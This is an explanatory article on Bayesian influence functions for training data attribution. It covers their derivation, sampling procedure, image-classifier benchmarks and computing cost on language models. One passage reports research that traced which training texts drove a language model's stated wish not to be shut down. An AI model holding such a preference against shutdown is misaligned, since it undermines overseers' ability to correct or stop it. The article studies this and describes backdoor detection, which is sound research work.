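# Sampling-based influence functions: the obstacles in going from small image models to large language models

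## What does a sampling-based influence estimate compute?

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples shape a machine-learning model's behaviour. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how much a measured quantity would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the example, or with a second copy of it, and measure the difference. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) calls repeated retraining "prohibitively expensive" for large language models, which are trained on enormous collections of text. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on the existing model.

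Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The classical calculation needs the inverse of a matrix with as many rows as the network has parameters. Sampling-based influence functions avoid that matrix by changing the trained parameters slightly at random, hundreds or thousands of times, and recording the loss on every example after each change. Two examples are scored as related when their losses rise and fall together. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to individual trained networks in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. On a small image classifier, their scores predict the effect of retraining about as well as those of the strongest competing method. They report less evidence for language models, and it is less favourable, a gap they attribute to difficulties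 with the sampling.

### The classical formula

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a list w of d adjustable numbers. The loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how badly the network predicts example i. In a language model, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual text. Training moves the weights to values w₀ where the total loss over the n training examples, L(w) = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w), is low. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ lists the slope of example i's loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of L, and describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction around w₀.

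The observable φ(w) is the quantity we want to explain. It can be anything computable from the weights, but it is usually the loss on a query example, such as a sentence the model wrote or an image it classified.

Now attach a multiplier ρᵢ to each training example's loss, so that ordinary training has every ρᵢ equal to 1. The influence of example i on φ is the rate at which φ changes as ρᵢ rises from 1 and the minimum of the total loss shifts in response. To find it, raise ρᵢ by a small amount h. The total gradient at w₀ was zero and is now h∇ℓᵢ. The weights must move by a step δ for which Hδ cancels that gradient, so δ = −hH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, and φ changes by ∇φᵀδ, the inner product of its gradient with the step. Dividing by h gives the classical formula:

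influence of i on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

When φ is a query loss, a negative influence means that extra weight on example i lowers that loss, so the example helps. Some authors compute H from the mean loss instead of the sum, which multiplies every score by n but doesn't change the ranking.

The formula can be checked on a network with a single weight w and two training examples, whose losses are ℓ₁ = (w − 1)² and ℓ₂ = (w + 1)². The first example pulls w towards 1 and the second towards −1. The total loss, 2w² + 2, has its minimum at w₀ = 0, where H = 4 and the slopes of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are −2 and +2. The influence of example 1 on the loss of example 2 is therefore −(2)(1/4)(−2) = 1, which predicts that multiplying ℓ₁ by 1.1 will raise ℓ₂ from 1 to about 1.1. Minimizing the reweighted total directly gives w ≈ 0.048 and ℓ₂ ≈ 1.098, close to the prediction.

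In a real network, H⁻¹ is hard to compute and may not exist. The image classifier in the retraining tests of Kreer and colleagues is tiny by current standards, with 1,972,792 weights, but its Hessian has nearly four trillion entries. The inverse may not exist because large networks have more weights than the data can determine, so the weights can move in some directions without changing the total loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, which makes the Hessian singular, meaning that it has no inverse. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, and at such a point some curvatures can be negative.

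The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of H and inverts H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. This amounts to penalising the weights for moving away from w₀, so it answers a narrower question. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) openly accepts the narrower question and estimates how a network would respond to the extra example if it had to stay close to its current weights and predictions. It also replaces H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature.

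Damping ensures that the inverse exists, but it still has to be computed. The crudest way to avoid this is GradSim (gradient similarity), which drops the matrix and takes the inner product of the two gradients, ∇φᵀ∇ℓᵢ. Examples whose gradients point the same way count as similar. GradSim ignores curvature, so it gives the same weight to directions in which the total loss rises steeply and directions in which it hardly rises. Its sign is also the reverse of the influence's. Aligned gradients give a positive GradSim but a negative influence in the classical formula, which has a minus sign.

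EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses a rough approximation of the curvature matrix. It treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that block with two matrices of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting the two small matrices inverts the approximate block. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the directions derived from the small matrices but measures the curvature along each of them again.

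Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of about 300 million. They had to leave out the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, and they searched only part of the training data. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced a model's stated wish not to be shut down. The 810-million-parameter model's top results merely shared phrases with the query, while the 52-billion-parameter model's top result was a passage of fiction in which a spaceship's crew talk to their lonely computer, Hal.

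### From one set of weights to a distribution

The classical derivation follows a single minimum as it moves. Real training does not pick out a single minimum. It starts from random weights and takes its data in random order, so a second run on the same data ends somewhere else. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that a training run is best seen as one draw from a distribution over weights, and that attribution should predict how this distribution changes with the data. One of their measures is the shift in the average of an observable. The Bayesian influence function computes such a shift for one particular distribution:

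p(w) ∝ exp(−Σⱼ ρⱼℓⱼ(w)) · π(w)

The probability of a set of weights falls exponentially as its total loss rises. The factor π(w) is a prior, a preference among weights that does not depend on the data. Since the losses are minus log-probabilities, setting every ρⱼ to 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. Nobody trains a large network by drawing weights from this distribution. The argument for using it as a stand-in for training is that a certain kind of noisy gradient descent settles into such a distribution, and ordinary training resembles that process.

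The average of φ under this distribution is a ratio, N/Z, where

N = ∫ φ(w) exp(−Σⱼ ρⱼℓⱼ(w)) π(w) dw

Z = ∫ exp(−Σⱼ ρⱼℓⱼ(w)) π(w) dw

Differentiating the exponential with respect to ρᵢ brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ(w). The derivative of N is therefore −Z·E[φℓᵢ], where E stands for the average under p, and the derivative of Z is −Z·E[ℓᵢ]. The quotient rule combines the two:

∂E[φ]/∂ρᵢ = −E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ]·E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

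This is the Bayesian influence function, or BIF. The covariance is positive when φ and ℓᵢ tend to be high together and low together. A positive covariance gives a negative BIF, so if φ is a query loss, extra weight on example i lowers the query's average loss.

The identity is older than its use on neural networks. Physicists know it as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates a system's fluctuations when undisturbed to its response to a small push. In Bayesian statistics, *Bias correction of posterior means using MCMC outputs* (2024) traces it to Gustafson's 1996 work on how sensitive a posterior is to single observations. Giordano and Broderick, in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (2023), use the same derivative to avoid running a new sampler for every reweighting of the data. The observable can also be something other than a query loss. In *Structural Inference*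 (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues study the internal parts of small language models using "susceptibilities", which they obtain by measuring how the total loss covaries with the loss on single tokens.

The derivation does not use a Hessian. Elliott and Murfet (2026) stress in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that the formula holds exactly for any posterior, singular or not, and for any amount of data. For example, if a model has a single weight w and its total loss is w⁴, the Hessian at the minimum is zero, so the classical formula divides by zero. The distribution proportional to exp(−w⁴) is still well defined, with a variance of about 0.34.

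### Keeping the distribution local

The full posterior of a deep network covers every region of low loss, including networks quite unlike the one in hand, and nobody can sample it properly. In any case the question is usually about one trained model. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, a device they take from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, who used it to measure the complexity of a network around its trained weights. The result is the localised posterior:

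p(w) ∝ exp(−β Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the Gaussian pulls the weights back to w₀. On its own, the Gaussian would give each weight a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or about 0.012 at the value of 7,000 used for the main language-model illustrations. The inverse temperature β scales the pull towards low loss. In practice, one tunes the product nβ, the effective inverse temperature, as a single number. Both settings are part of the definition of the quantity being estimated, so changing them changes what the method estimates as well as how accurately.

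The derivation still holds because the Gaussian does not depend on any ρᵢ. The temperature only multiplies the covariance by β, a factor that rescales all scores equally and that Kreer and colleagues leave out of the BIF. But the Gaussian changes what the result means. It keeps the reweighted distribution near the old weights w₀, so the local BIF measures how a cloud of networks around w₀ responds to the reweighting. Experiments have to show whether that response resembles the effect of retraining from scratch.

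### The sampling procedure

To estimate the covariance one needs weights drawn from the localised posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced in 2011, produces them with a small change to ordinary training. Each step computes the average gradient ḡ(w) over a small random batch of training examples, moves a little way downhill, and adds random noise:

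w′ = w − (ε/2)·[nβ·ḡ(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + ξ

Here ε is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε in every weight. The first term in the brackets pulls towards low loss and the second towards the trained weights, while the noise keeps the sampler from settling. For the two-example network with β = 1, γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and both examples in the batch, the total loss has a slope of 2.4 at w = 0.6. The localising pull adds 0.6, so the weight drifts by −0.15 to 0.45. The noise then moves it by about 0.32 in either direction. A single step is mostly noise, so the drift shapes the distribution only over many steps.

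Welling and Teh showed that the visited weights become true posterior samples as the step size shrinks towards zero. Kreer and colleagues keep the step size fixed, which leaves some bias. Their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights w₀.
2. Compute the loss on every training example under study and on every query, and store all of them.
3. Take one SGLD step, using a random batch of training data.
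4. Go back to step 2 until the run is long enough, then start again from w₀ with new random noise.
5. Compute the covariance between each training example's stored losses and each query's, and reverse the sign.

A draw is the set of losses measured at one stored set of weights, and a chain is one run from w₀. An example's loss trace is the sequence of its losses over all the draws. The program can discard each set of weights once it has measured the losses, so it needs to keep only the traces. Measuring the losses takes most of the compute, because every draw requires a pass through the network for every example. The batch in step 3 is used only to move the weights and need not contain any of the examples under study.

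A chain begins at the trained weights, where the loss is unusually low, and takes a while to reach the distances that are typical of the localised posterior. Draws from this burn-in period misrepresent the distribution, and Kreer and colleagues discard them for some runs. Several chains cover the region around w₀ better than one. Kreer and colleagues ran five chains of 1,000 draws each, with a burn-in of 100 steps, for their main language-model illustrations, and four chains of 100 draws, with no burn-in, for the small image classifier. Their language-model chains moved only some of the weights, chiefly those in the attention layers. They also report that a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight gives better results over a wider range of settings.

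Suppose that five draws for the two-example network land at the following values of w, listed by size.

| w | ℓ₁ = (w − 1)² | ℓ₂ = (w + 1)² | Product of deviations from the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 2.56 | 0.16 | −1.40 |
| −0.2 | 1.44 | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 | −1.40 |

The two middle columns are the loss traces, each with a mean of 1.16. The products add up to −3.07, and dividing by four, one less than the number of draws, gives a covariance of −0.77. The estimated BIF is the negative of this, +0.77. More weight on example 1 therefore raises the loss of example 2, as expected for examples that pull in opposite directions. The network is simple enough to work out the exact answer, 0.72, so the estimate has a sampling error of 0.05.

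### Scores for tokens, and scores as correlations

The same traces can yield much finer scores. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the program stores these losses separately, it can compute a covariance for every pair of a training token and a query token. A per-token score refers to the weight on the prediction of that token, which itself stays in the text as context for the others. The covariances over all pairs add up to the score for the two passages. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found high correlations between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". EK-FAC's per-token scores, by contrast, give the effect of each training token on the query as a whole.

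An example whose loss varies widely between draws has a large raw covariance with almost everything, so it can rank first for many unrelated queries. The normalised BIF corrects for this by dividing by the standard deviations of both losses, which turns the covariance into a correlation between −1 and 1. Strictly, it keeps the minus sign of the BIF, but Kreer and colleagues plot the correlation itself so that related tokens score high. In the two-example network, both losses have an exact variance of 0.88, so the correlation is −0.72/0.88 = −0.82 and the normalised BIF is +0.82.

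A correlation is no longer the rate at which the query's loss responds to a training example. Dividing by each training example's standard deviation can also change how the examples rank for a fixed query, although dividing by the query's standard deviation cannot. An example with a small but very consistent effect may rank above one with a larger, noisier effect.

### How the BIF relates to the classical formula

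The sampler never sees a Hessian, yet under ideal conditions it reproduces the classical formula. Suppose that the total loss around w₀ is close to a quadratic bowl, and set β = 1. The localised posterior is then close to a Gaussian centred on w₀ whose covariance matrix is K = (H + γI)⁻¹. Write δ = w − w₀ for the displacement and expand both functions around w₀, with A for the Hessian of φ and B for the Hessian of ℓᵢ:

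φ(w) ≈ φ(w₀) + ∇φᵀδ + ½ δᵀAδ

ℓᵢ(w) ≈ ℓᵢ(w₀) + ∇ℓᵢᵀδ + ½ δᵀBδ

The constants do not vary and drop out of the covariance. The two linear terms together contribute ∇φᵀK∇ℓᵢ, and the two quadratic terms ½ tr(AKBK), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A linear term and a quadratic one contribute nothing together, because a Gaussian is symmetric about its centre. Hence

BIF ≈ −∇φᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ − ½ tr(AKBK)

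The leading term is the classical influence with a damped Hessian, where the localisation strength γ acts as the damping constant. At other temperatures, βH replaces H. Elliott and Murfet show why random sampling can be used instead of matrix inversion. The classical formula divides by the curvature, so it weights flat directions heavily. The sampler produces the same weighting because it moves furthest in directions where the total loss rises least, so losses that vary along those directions have large covariances.

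The expansion is exact in the two-example network. The leading term is −(2)(1/5)(−2) = 0.80 and the second-order term is −½ · 2 · (1/5) · 2 · (1/5) = −0.08, which add up to the 0.72 above. The 0.80 arises because extra weight on example 1 shifts the centre of the distribution to the right, which raises the loss of example 2. The extra weight also makes the bowl steeper and the distribution narrower, which lowers the average of any loss that curves upwards, here by 0.08. The classical formula accounts only for the shift of the centre.

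Kreer and colleagues present such terms as an advantage of the BIF, since they carry information about the shape of the loss that the classical formula lacks. The trace term is only part of that information. Elliott and Murfet work out the next order in full for observables whose gradient vanishes at w₀, and find further terms of the same size that involve third derivatives, including those of the total loss. A purely Gaussian approximation omits the terms with third derivatives of the total loss, because it treats that loss as exactly quadratic.

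H grows in proportion to n, so in a well-behaved model the leading term shrinks like 1/n and the corrections like 1/n². For large n, the BIF and the damped classical influence therefore rank examples in nearly the same way in such a model. Kreer and colleagues state that the Gaussian approximation behind this argument is invalid for neural networks, whose Hessians are singular. Along a flat direction, only the localising pull and the higher derivatives of the loss limit how far the sampler moves. The sampler can still estimate the covariance there, but no theorem guarantees that the covariance stays close to the damped classical value.

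## How well does it work on small image models?

Small image classifiers are the fairest test of an influence method, because researchers can retrain one a hundred times and compare the results with the method's predictions. Removing one image among tens of thousands usually changes the loss on a query by less than retraining on identical data does, so the standard test is to remove large random portions of the training set at once.

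### The linear datamodelling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To compute it, one draws equal-sized random subsets of the training set, retrains the network on each and records the query's loss. The attribution method predicts each loss by adding up the query's scores for the training examples in that subset. The LDS for the query is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The method's LDS is the average over all queries.

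Suppose four training examples, a, b, c and d, have influences of −3, −1, 0 and +2 on a query's loss, and retraining on each of four pairs of them gives these losses.

| Training subset | Sum of influences | Loss after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | −4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | −3 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| b, d | +1 | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |
| c, d | +2 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |

The prediction puts the last two subsets in the wrong order. With m subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ranks. Here D = 2 and m = 4, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

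Even a perfect influence function might not reach 1, because the sum treats each example's effect as independent of the others. If two training images are near-copies, removing either one changes little but removing both may change a lot, which a sum of separate scores can't capture. The test also takes a lot of compute, though Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough, because the average over many queries stabilizes quickly.

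### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Kreer and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Their network was a ResNet-9 with about two million weights. They set aside 2,500 training images for a warm-up phase and used all 10,000 test images as queries. From the remaining 47,500 training images they picked an attribution set of varying size, the images whose influence they would score. They then retrained the network 100 times on random subsets containing between 10% and 70% of the attribution set.

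The experiments compared the BIF with EK-FAC, GradSim and TRAK. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced together with the LDS, compresses each gradient with a random projection and corrects for curvature in the compressed space. It normally averages over several trained networks, but here it had only one, like the other methods, so its result is only a reference point and doesn't show how well TRAK can perform.

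The experiment ran five times with different random seeds. On average, the BIF matched EK-FAC, and both consistently beat GradSim and TRAK. All the methods scored higher as the attribution set shrank. The BIF was slightly ahead of EK-FAC on small sets and slightly behind on large ones, where the gap was within the margin of error. The BIF took about five times as long as EK-FAC, largely because EK-FAC's preparatory stage is short for such a small network.

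It is unclear why the BIF leads on small sets. Kreer and colleagues suggest that higher-order terms, which the classical formula lacks, may explain it, but they cannot rule out errors in EK-FAC's approximation of the curvature or some more mundane difference. The experiment's design also casts doubt on the higher-order explanation. Whatever the size of the attribution set, both methods used the full training data, EK-FAC to fit its curvature matrices and the BIF to drive the sampler. The higher-order terms in the scores were therefore no larger for the small sets, and only the retrained networks differed.

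Those networks also had very little training. The original network made eight passes through its data, or roughly 370 gradient steps at the listed batch size of 1,024. The retrained networks made one pass through theirs. In the smallest case, with a tenth of the data as the attribution set and a tenth of that in each subset, a network sees 475 images, which is less than one batch, so it takes a single step apart from the warm-up. In that case, the LDS measures how well the scores predict the very beginning of training, and it isn't obvious that this carries over to a fully trained network.

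### Why the runs disagreed

The LDS varied substantially from seed to seed, although the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim gave consistent results within each run. Kreer and colleagues suggest this may be because either the LDS does not reliably evaluate attribution methods, or influence functions in general do not capture the real effect of individual training examples.

The randomness of training probably accounts for some of the variation. The network was retrained only once on each subset, so the losses depend on the randomness of that run as well as on the choice of images. That randomness can raise the loss on thousands of queries at once, and averaging over 10,000 queries does not remove this shared error. Retraining several times on each subset and averaging the losses would help to identify the cause. The problem would be the measurement if the LDS then rose and stopped varying, and the influence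 functions if the LDS stayed low or still depended on which trained network supplied the scores.

This problem affects the comparison between methods less, because the scores of the BIF and EK-FAC rise and fall together across runs. The gap between them within each run is therefore a better measure of their relative merit than two averages with wide error bars, and that gap is small.

### Ranking subsets or ranking queries

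The original LDS of Park and colleagues fixes a query and ranks the subsets. The formula that Kreer and colleagues print instead fixes a subset, ranks all the queries by predicted and by actual loss, and averages the correlation over the 100 subsets. Like the original, the definition in the attribution library *dattri* (2024) scores one query at a time.

The two versions can give very different scores. Suppose we add a second, harder query to the example above, with influences of +5, +4, +3 and +1 from a, b, c and d. Its sums for the four subsets are 9, 8, 5 and 4, and its losses after retraining are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The predicted order is the reverse of the actual order, so this query has an LDS of −1, and the average over the two queries is −0.1. The printed formula gives a perfect 1, because in every subset the second query has both the higher sum and the higher loss.

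The printed version can thus give a high score to a method that predicts which queries are hard, even if it is wrong about which training examples matter. A query's BIF scores, summed over the whole attribution set, equal minus the covariance between its loss and the set's total loss. The sum over a random subset is a scaled-down copy of that total, plus some variation that depends on the images in the subset. Only the variation is relevant to attribution, and across 10,000 queries of very unequal difficulty, differences in the scaled-down total could easily be much larger. Normalisation also affects the two versions differently, because dividing all of a query's scores by the standard deviation of its loss doesn't change the order of the subsets but can change the order of the queries.

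It is unclear which version produced the published results. The sampling library Kreer and colleagues used, *DevInterp*, lists the sampler and the BIF among its features, but neither shows what they ranked. Their results for a small language model, also with 100 subsets, hint at the usual version, which ranks the subsets separately for each query. They report standard deviations between 0.109 and 0.125. Rank correlations over 100 items vary by about 0.10 through chance alone, so this is roughly the spread to expect from that version. If they used it, the printed formula is just a slip. If they ranked the queries instead, the BIF and EK-FAC were still compared on the same test, but it was a weaker test of attribution, and its values aren't comparable with LDS figures from other work.

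### Sensitivity to settings and to the number of draws

Kreer and colleagues, who presented the method at ICLR 2026, listed the choice of sampler settings among its limitations, but on CIFAR-10 the choice mattered little. They tried effective inverse temperatures from 100 to 3,000 and localisation strengths from 1,000 to 100,000, each with and without a burn-in of 100 steps. Some of the 40 combinations made the sampler diverge and produced no score. With the burn-in, the LDS was stable across the rest as long as the loss trace had converged, meaning that the loss was fluctuating around a steady level.

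This rule is convenient because one can check it without retraining. The evidence for it is fairly narrow, though. The sweep used only one attribution set size, a tenth of the data, and did not vary the step size. The main comparison also used no burn-in, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to it.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also varied the number of draws, but on a bigger network, a PreAct ResNet-18, and to detect images that trigger a backdoor in it. The makers of a public benchmark had blended a pattern into 5% of the network's CIFAR-10 training images and labelled all of those images as one class, so that the pattern triggers that class. Lyons Keenan and colleagues correlate the loss trace of a test image with those of a set of trusted images, and flag the test image if the correlations are low. Since the true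 label of a test image is unknown, they compute its loss from the label that the network predicts. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored image is scored as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Detection was unstable below 100 draws and steady from about 250. By 500 draws, every variant of the detector had an AUROC above 0.95. All the variants also did well across a wide range of temperatures when the localisation strength was above 1,000. At weaker localisation, the variants that average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average performed better. This class-wise averaging reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images.

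The CIFAR-10 retraining results use 400 draws, which is within the steady range, but detection is an easier task than ranking training images. The detector only has to separate two groups of images, and it averages over as many as 2,500 trusted images, so errors in the individual correlations partly cancel. A ranking depends on those individual correlations. The trusted images also don't come from the training set, so the detection experiment can't show whether a high correlation predicts the effect of training on an image.

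### Comparisons on Inception-v1

Inception-v1 is a classifier with about seven million weights for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Kreer and colleagues compared the images that the normalised BIF and EK-FAC ranked highest, using 15 chains of 1,000 draws for the BIF. They did no retraining for this model. In three of the four examples they show, the two methods agree on the most influential training image. The top images for a fox terrier include other wire-haired dogs, those for a rotary telephone include a camera and some appliances, and those for a lemon include oranges and apples.

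The methods sometimes disagree about the sign. For example, giving certain pictures of oranges more weight lowers the loss on the lemon according to the BIF, but raises it according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions. Oranges could help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. They suspect that their settings captured the coarser resolution, which might also explain why they found few strongly negative correlations. Retraining Inception-v1 with fewer oranges would show which sign holds in practice.

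Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that they measure influence accurately unless retraining confirms it. Park and colleagues call the inspection of top-ranked examples "often subjective and unreliable", and note that visual similarity does not fully capture how one image influences another. Given a photograph of a terrier, a search for similar-looking photographs would also return terriers, so finding them among the top-ranked examples is not strong evidence of influence.

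### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) used measurement instead of inspection in *The Loss Kernel*. Their loss kernel is the matrix of covariances between the losses of all pairs of inputs. It is the BIF with the sign reversed and no distinction between training examples and queries. They computed the normalised version on Inception-v1 for 10,000 ImageNet validation images, which took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

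ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as "animal" down to single breeds of dog. For each image, Adam and colleagues took the 30 most correlated images from other classes and counted how often these shared a category with it at each level. The images shared categories more often than chance would predict, and the effect was strongest at intermediate levels. The kernel of the untrained network showed almost none of this structure. A rough division between animals and things appeared by step 710 of training, and dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388.

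They left out pairs from the same class because of an artefact. The sampler also adds noise to the last layer of weights, which converts the network's internal features into a score for each class. A random change there can raise or lower the loss on every lemon at once, whatever the network has learned about lemons. At some settings this effect dominated the correlations, and ten SGLD steps on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels perfectly. The artefact may have made the BIF look better in the Inception-v1 comparisons above, where the top-ranked images often share the query's class, but it does not explain the oranges.

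Class labels could matter for the LDS as well. A subset that happens to contain few frogs will tend to raise the loss on frogs, so a method that used only the labels might put some of the subsets in the right order. The number of images from any one class typically varies by about 14% when each of 4,750 images has a one-in-ten chance of selection, but by only 1.5% when each subset contains half of all 47,500 images. The larger variation may be one reason every method scored higher on small attribution sets. Kreer and colleagues report no labels-only baseline, which would show whether labels affect the LDS in this way.

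The localisation strength, γ, affected which images counted as similar. At γ = 100, an image's nearest neighbours tended to match it in colour, while at γ = 1,300 they followed the WordNet categories more closely. The kernel stabilised somewhere between 900 and 1,500. The CIFAR-10 sweep began at 1,000, so its stable scores do not show that weaker localisation would have been harmless, although the two networks may have different thresholds. Adam and colleagues also found that the quality of the correlations depended significantly on the total number of draws.

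Two of their experiments had known answers. In the first, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. If a network used entirely separate weights for each task, the covariance between a loss on one and a loss on the other would be exactly zero under the localised posterior. The measured covariances between tasks clustered tightly around zero, and those within a task were much larger. In the second, they mislabelled 1,000 ImageNet training images. The variance of each image's loss alone distinguished these from correctly labelled images with an AUROC of 0.958. Neither experiment involved removing data and retraining.

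### What made these cases easy

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, with a single loss, and images of the same or related classes have strongly correlated losses, which a few hundred draws can reveal. The chains also settled quickly. In the basic SGLD update with the CIFAR-10 settings, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and a localisation strength of 10,000, the localising pull alone removes 5% of the distance from the trained weights at each step. After a few dozen steps, a chain's position therefore depends little on where it started, and 100 draws cover several periods of that length. The networks were also small enough for the sampler to move all their weights, whereas the language-model experiments moved only some.

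The greatest advantage of small image models was probably that retraining them takes little compute. Kreer and colleagues could therefore try 40 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10 and see how well each one predicted real outcomes. Anyone who applies the method to a model that takes too much compute to retrain has to choose the settings without that check.

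## How does the cost grow with the model and the data?

On CIFAR-10, the BIF took about five times as long as EK-FAC. On a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the BIF was about 100 times faster, but that comparison covered only 400 training texts. The number of examples affects the BIF's running time far more than EK-FAC's, because the sampler has to measure the loss on every example again at every draw. The BIF can therefore take little compute for a few hundred texts but as much as hundreds of training runs for a whole training set.

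### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs an example through the network and gives its loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient and takes about twice as much arithmetic, so getting a gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Both passes take time proportional to d, the number of weights, and to the length of the example.

Suppose a run of N draws covers n training examples and q queries, and each SGLD step uses a batch of m examples. At every draw, the program makes n + q forward passes to measure the losses and computes m gradients to move the weights. Counted in forward passes, the total is

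BIF cost ≈ N(n + q + 3m)

Kreer and colleagues give the compute required as O(N(n + q)d). This leaves out the gradient steps, which add much compute only when the batch is large compared with the set of examples under study.

EK-FAC has a fitting stage and a scoring stage. Fitting computes gradients for N_fit examples to build two small matrices for each layer, decomposes the matrices, and goes through the examples again to correct the curvatures. For a layer with a inputs and b outputs, the decomposition takes operations proportional to a³ + b³, so Kreer and colleagues estimate that fitting takes O(N_fit·d + Σ(a³ + b³)) operations, where the sum runs over the layers. They estimate that scoring takes O(nqd) operations, assuming the program recomputes the training gradients for every query.

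Software can avoid most of that recomputation by keeping the gradients of many queries in memory during a single pass through the training examples. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed several attribution packages on Pythia-410M with 1,024 training sequences. Kronfluence, the package that Kreer and colleagues used for EK-FAC, took 347 seconds for one query and 360 seconds for 16. Extra queries therefore add much less time than the formula implies, as long as their gradients fit in memory.

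For a fixed number of draws and fitting examples, the running time of both the BIF and EK-FAC grows in proportion to the size of the model, except for EK-FAC's decompositions. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, and the decomposition time grows with the cube, so the time per weight grows with the width. In the Qwen family of language models, the width rises from 896 at 0.5 billion weights to 8,192 at 110 billion. The largest of these models is therefore more than 200 times the size of the smallest, and its decomposition time per weight is about nine times as long. This gives the BIF an advantage on large models, provided that they don't need more draws.

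The BIF stores N(n + q) losses, regardless of the model's size. EK-FAC stores matrices with a² + b² entries for every layer, so its storage grows with the model but not with the number of examples it scores. The BIF's sampler also needs GPU memory that grows with the model, because it holds the moving weights, a fixed copy of the trained weights and the gradient.

### The Pythia benchmark

Pythia is a family of open language models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Kreer and colleagues took 400 sequences from the Pile and 18 prompt-completion pairs as queries, and cut or padded every sequence to 150 tokens. They ran four chains of 500 draws, with batches of 32, on four A100 GPUs. They fitted EK-FAC on a million texts from an existing subset of the Pile, chosen by clustering to represent the whole.

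On the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same peak GPU memory. EK-FAC's fitted factors for Pythia-2.8B took 41 GiB of disk space, about eight times as much as the model's weights stored at two bytes each. The BIF's loss traces for whole sequences come to 836,000 numbers, or about 3 megabytes.

Counting the passes suggests a smaller gap. The BIF needed 2,000 × (400 + 18 + 96), or about a million forward passes. EK-FAC's two rounds of gradients for a million fitting texts were equivalent to about six million forward passes, if those texts were as long as the others. Building and decomposing the matrices explains some of the remaining difference. Kronfluence's most extreme memory-saving mode, which moves part of the calculation to the CPU, probably explains some too. Kreer and colleagues had to use it because EK-FAC otherwise ran out of memory.

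The small data subset favours the BIF because EK-FAC must complete its whole fit even to score only 400 sequences. Each additional training sequence takes 2,000 forward passes with the BIF, but with EK-FAC it takes one gradient, equivalent to three forward passes, plus a comparison with each query. If EK-FAC's total time stays close to the time its fit takes, while the BIF's grows in proportion to the work, a hundredfold lead for the BIF at 400 sequences disappears at about 50,000 sequences, or 7.5 million tokens. The two methods would be level at only about 3,000 sequences if we counted passes instead of time. A smaller fitting set would lower both figures, although Kreer and colleagues note that the choice of fitting data affects EK-FAC's scores.

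Choosing settings also reduces the sampling method's speed advantage, because each new temperature or localisation strength requires a new run. A sweep of 40 combinations, like the one on CIFAR-10, would shrink a hundredfold advantage to about two and a half if each trial were a full run. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that calibration could take up most of the total time for either method, but they found that EK-FAC worked well with its default settings. The benchmark compared the methods' speed but not the accuracy of their scores, because retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute.

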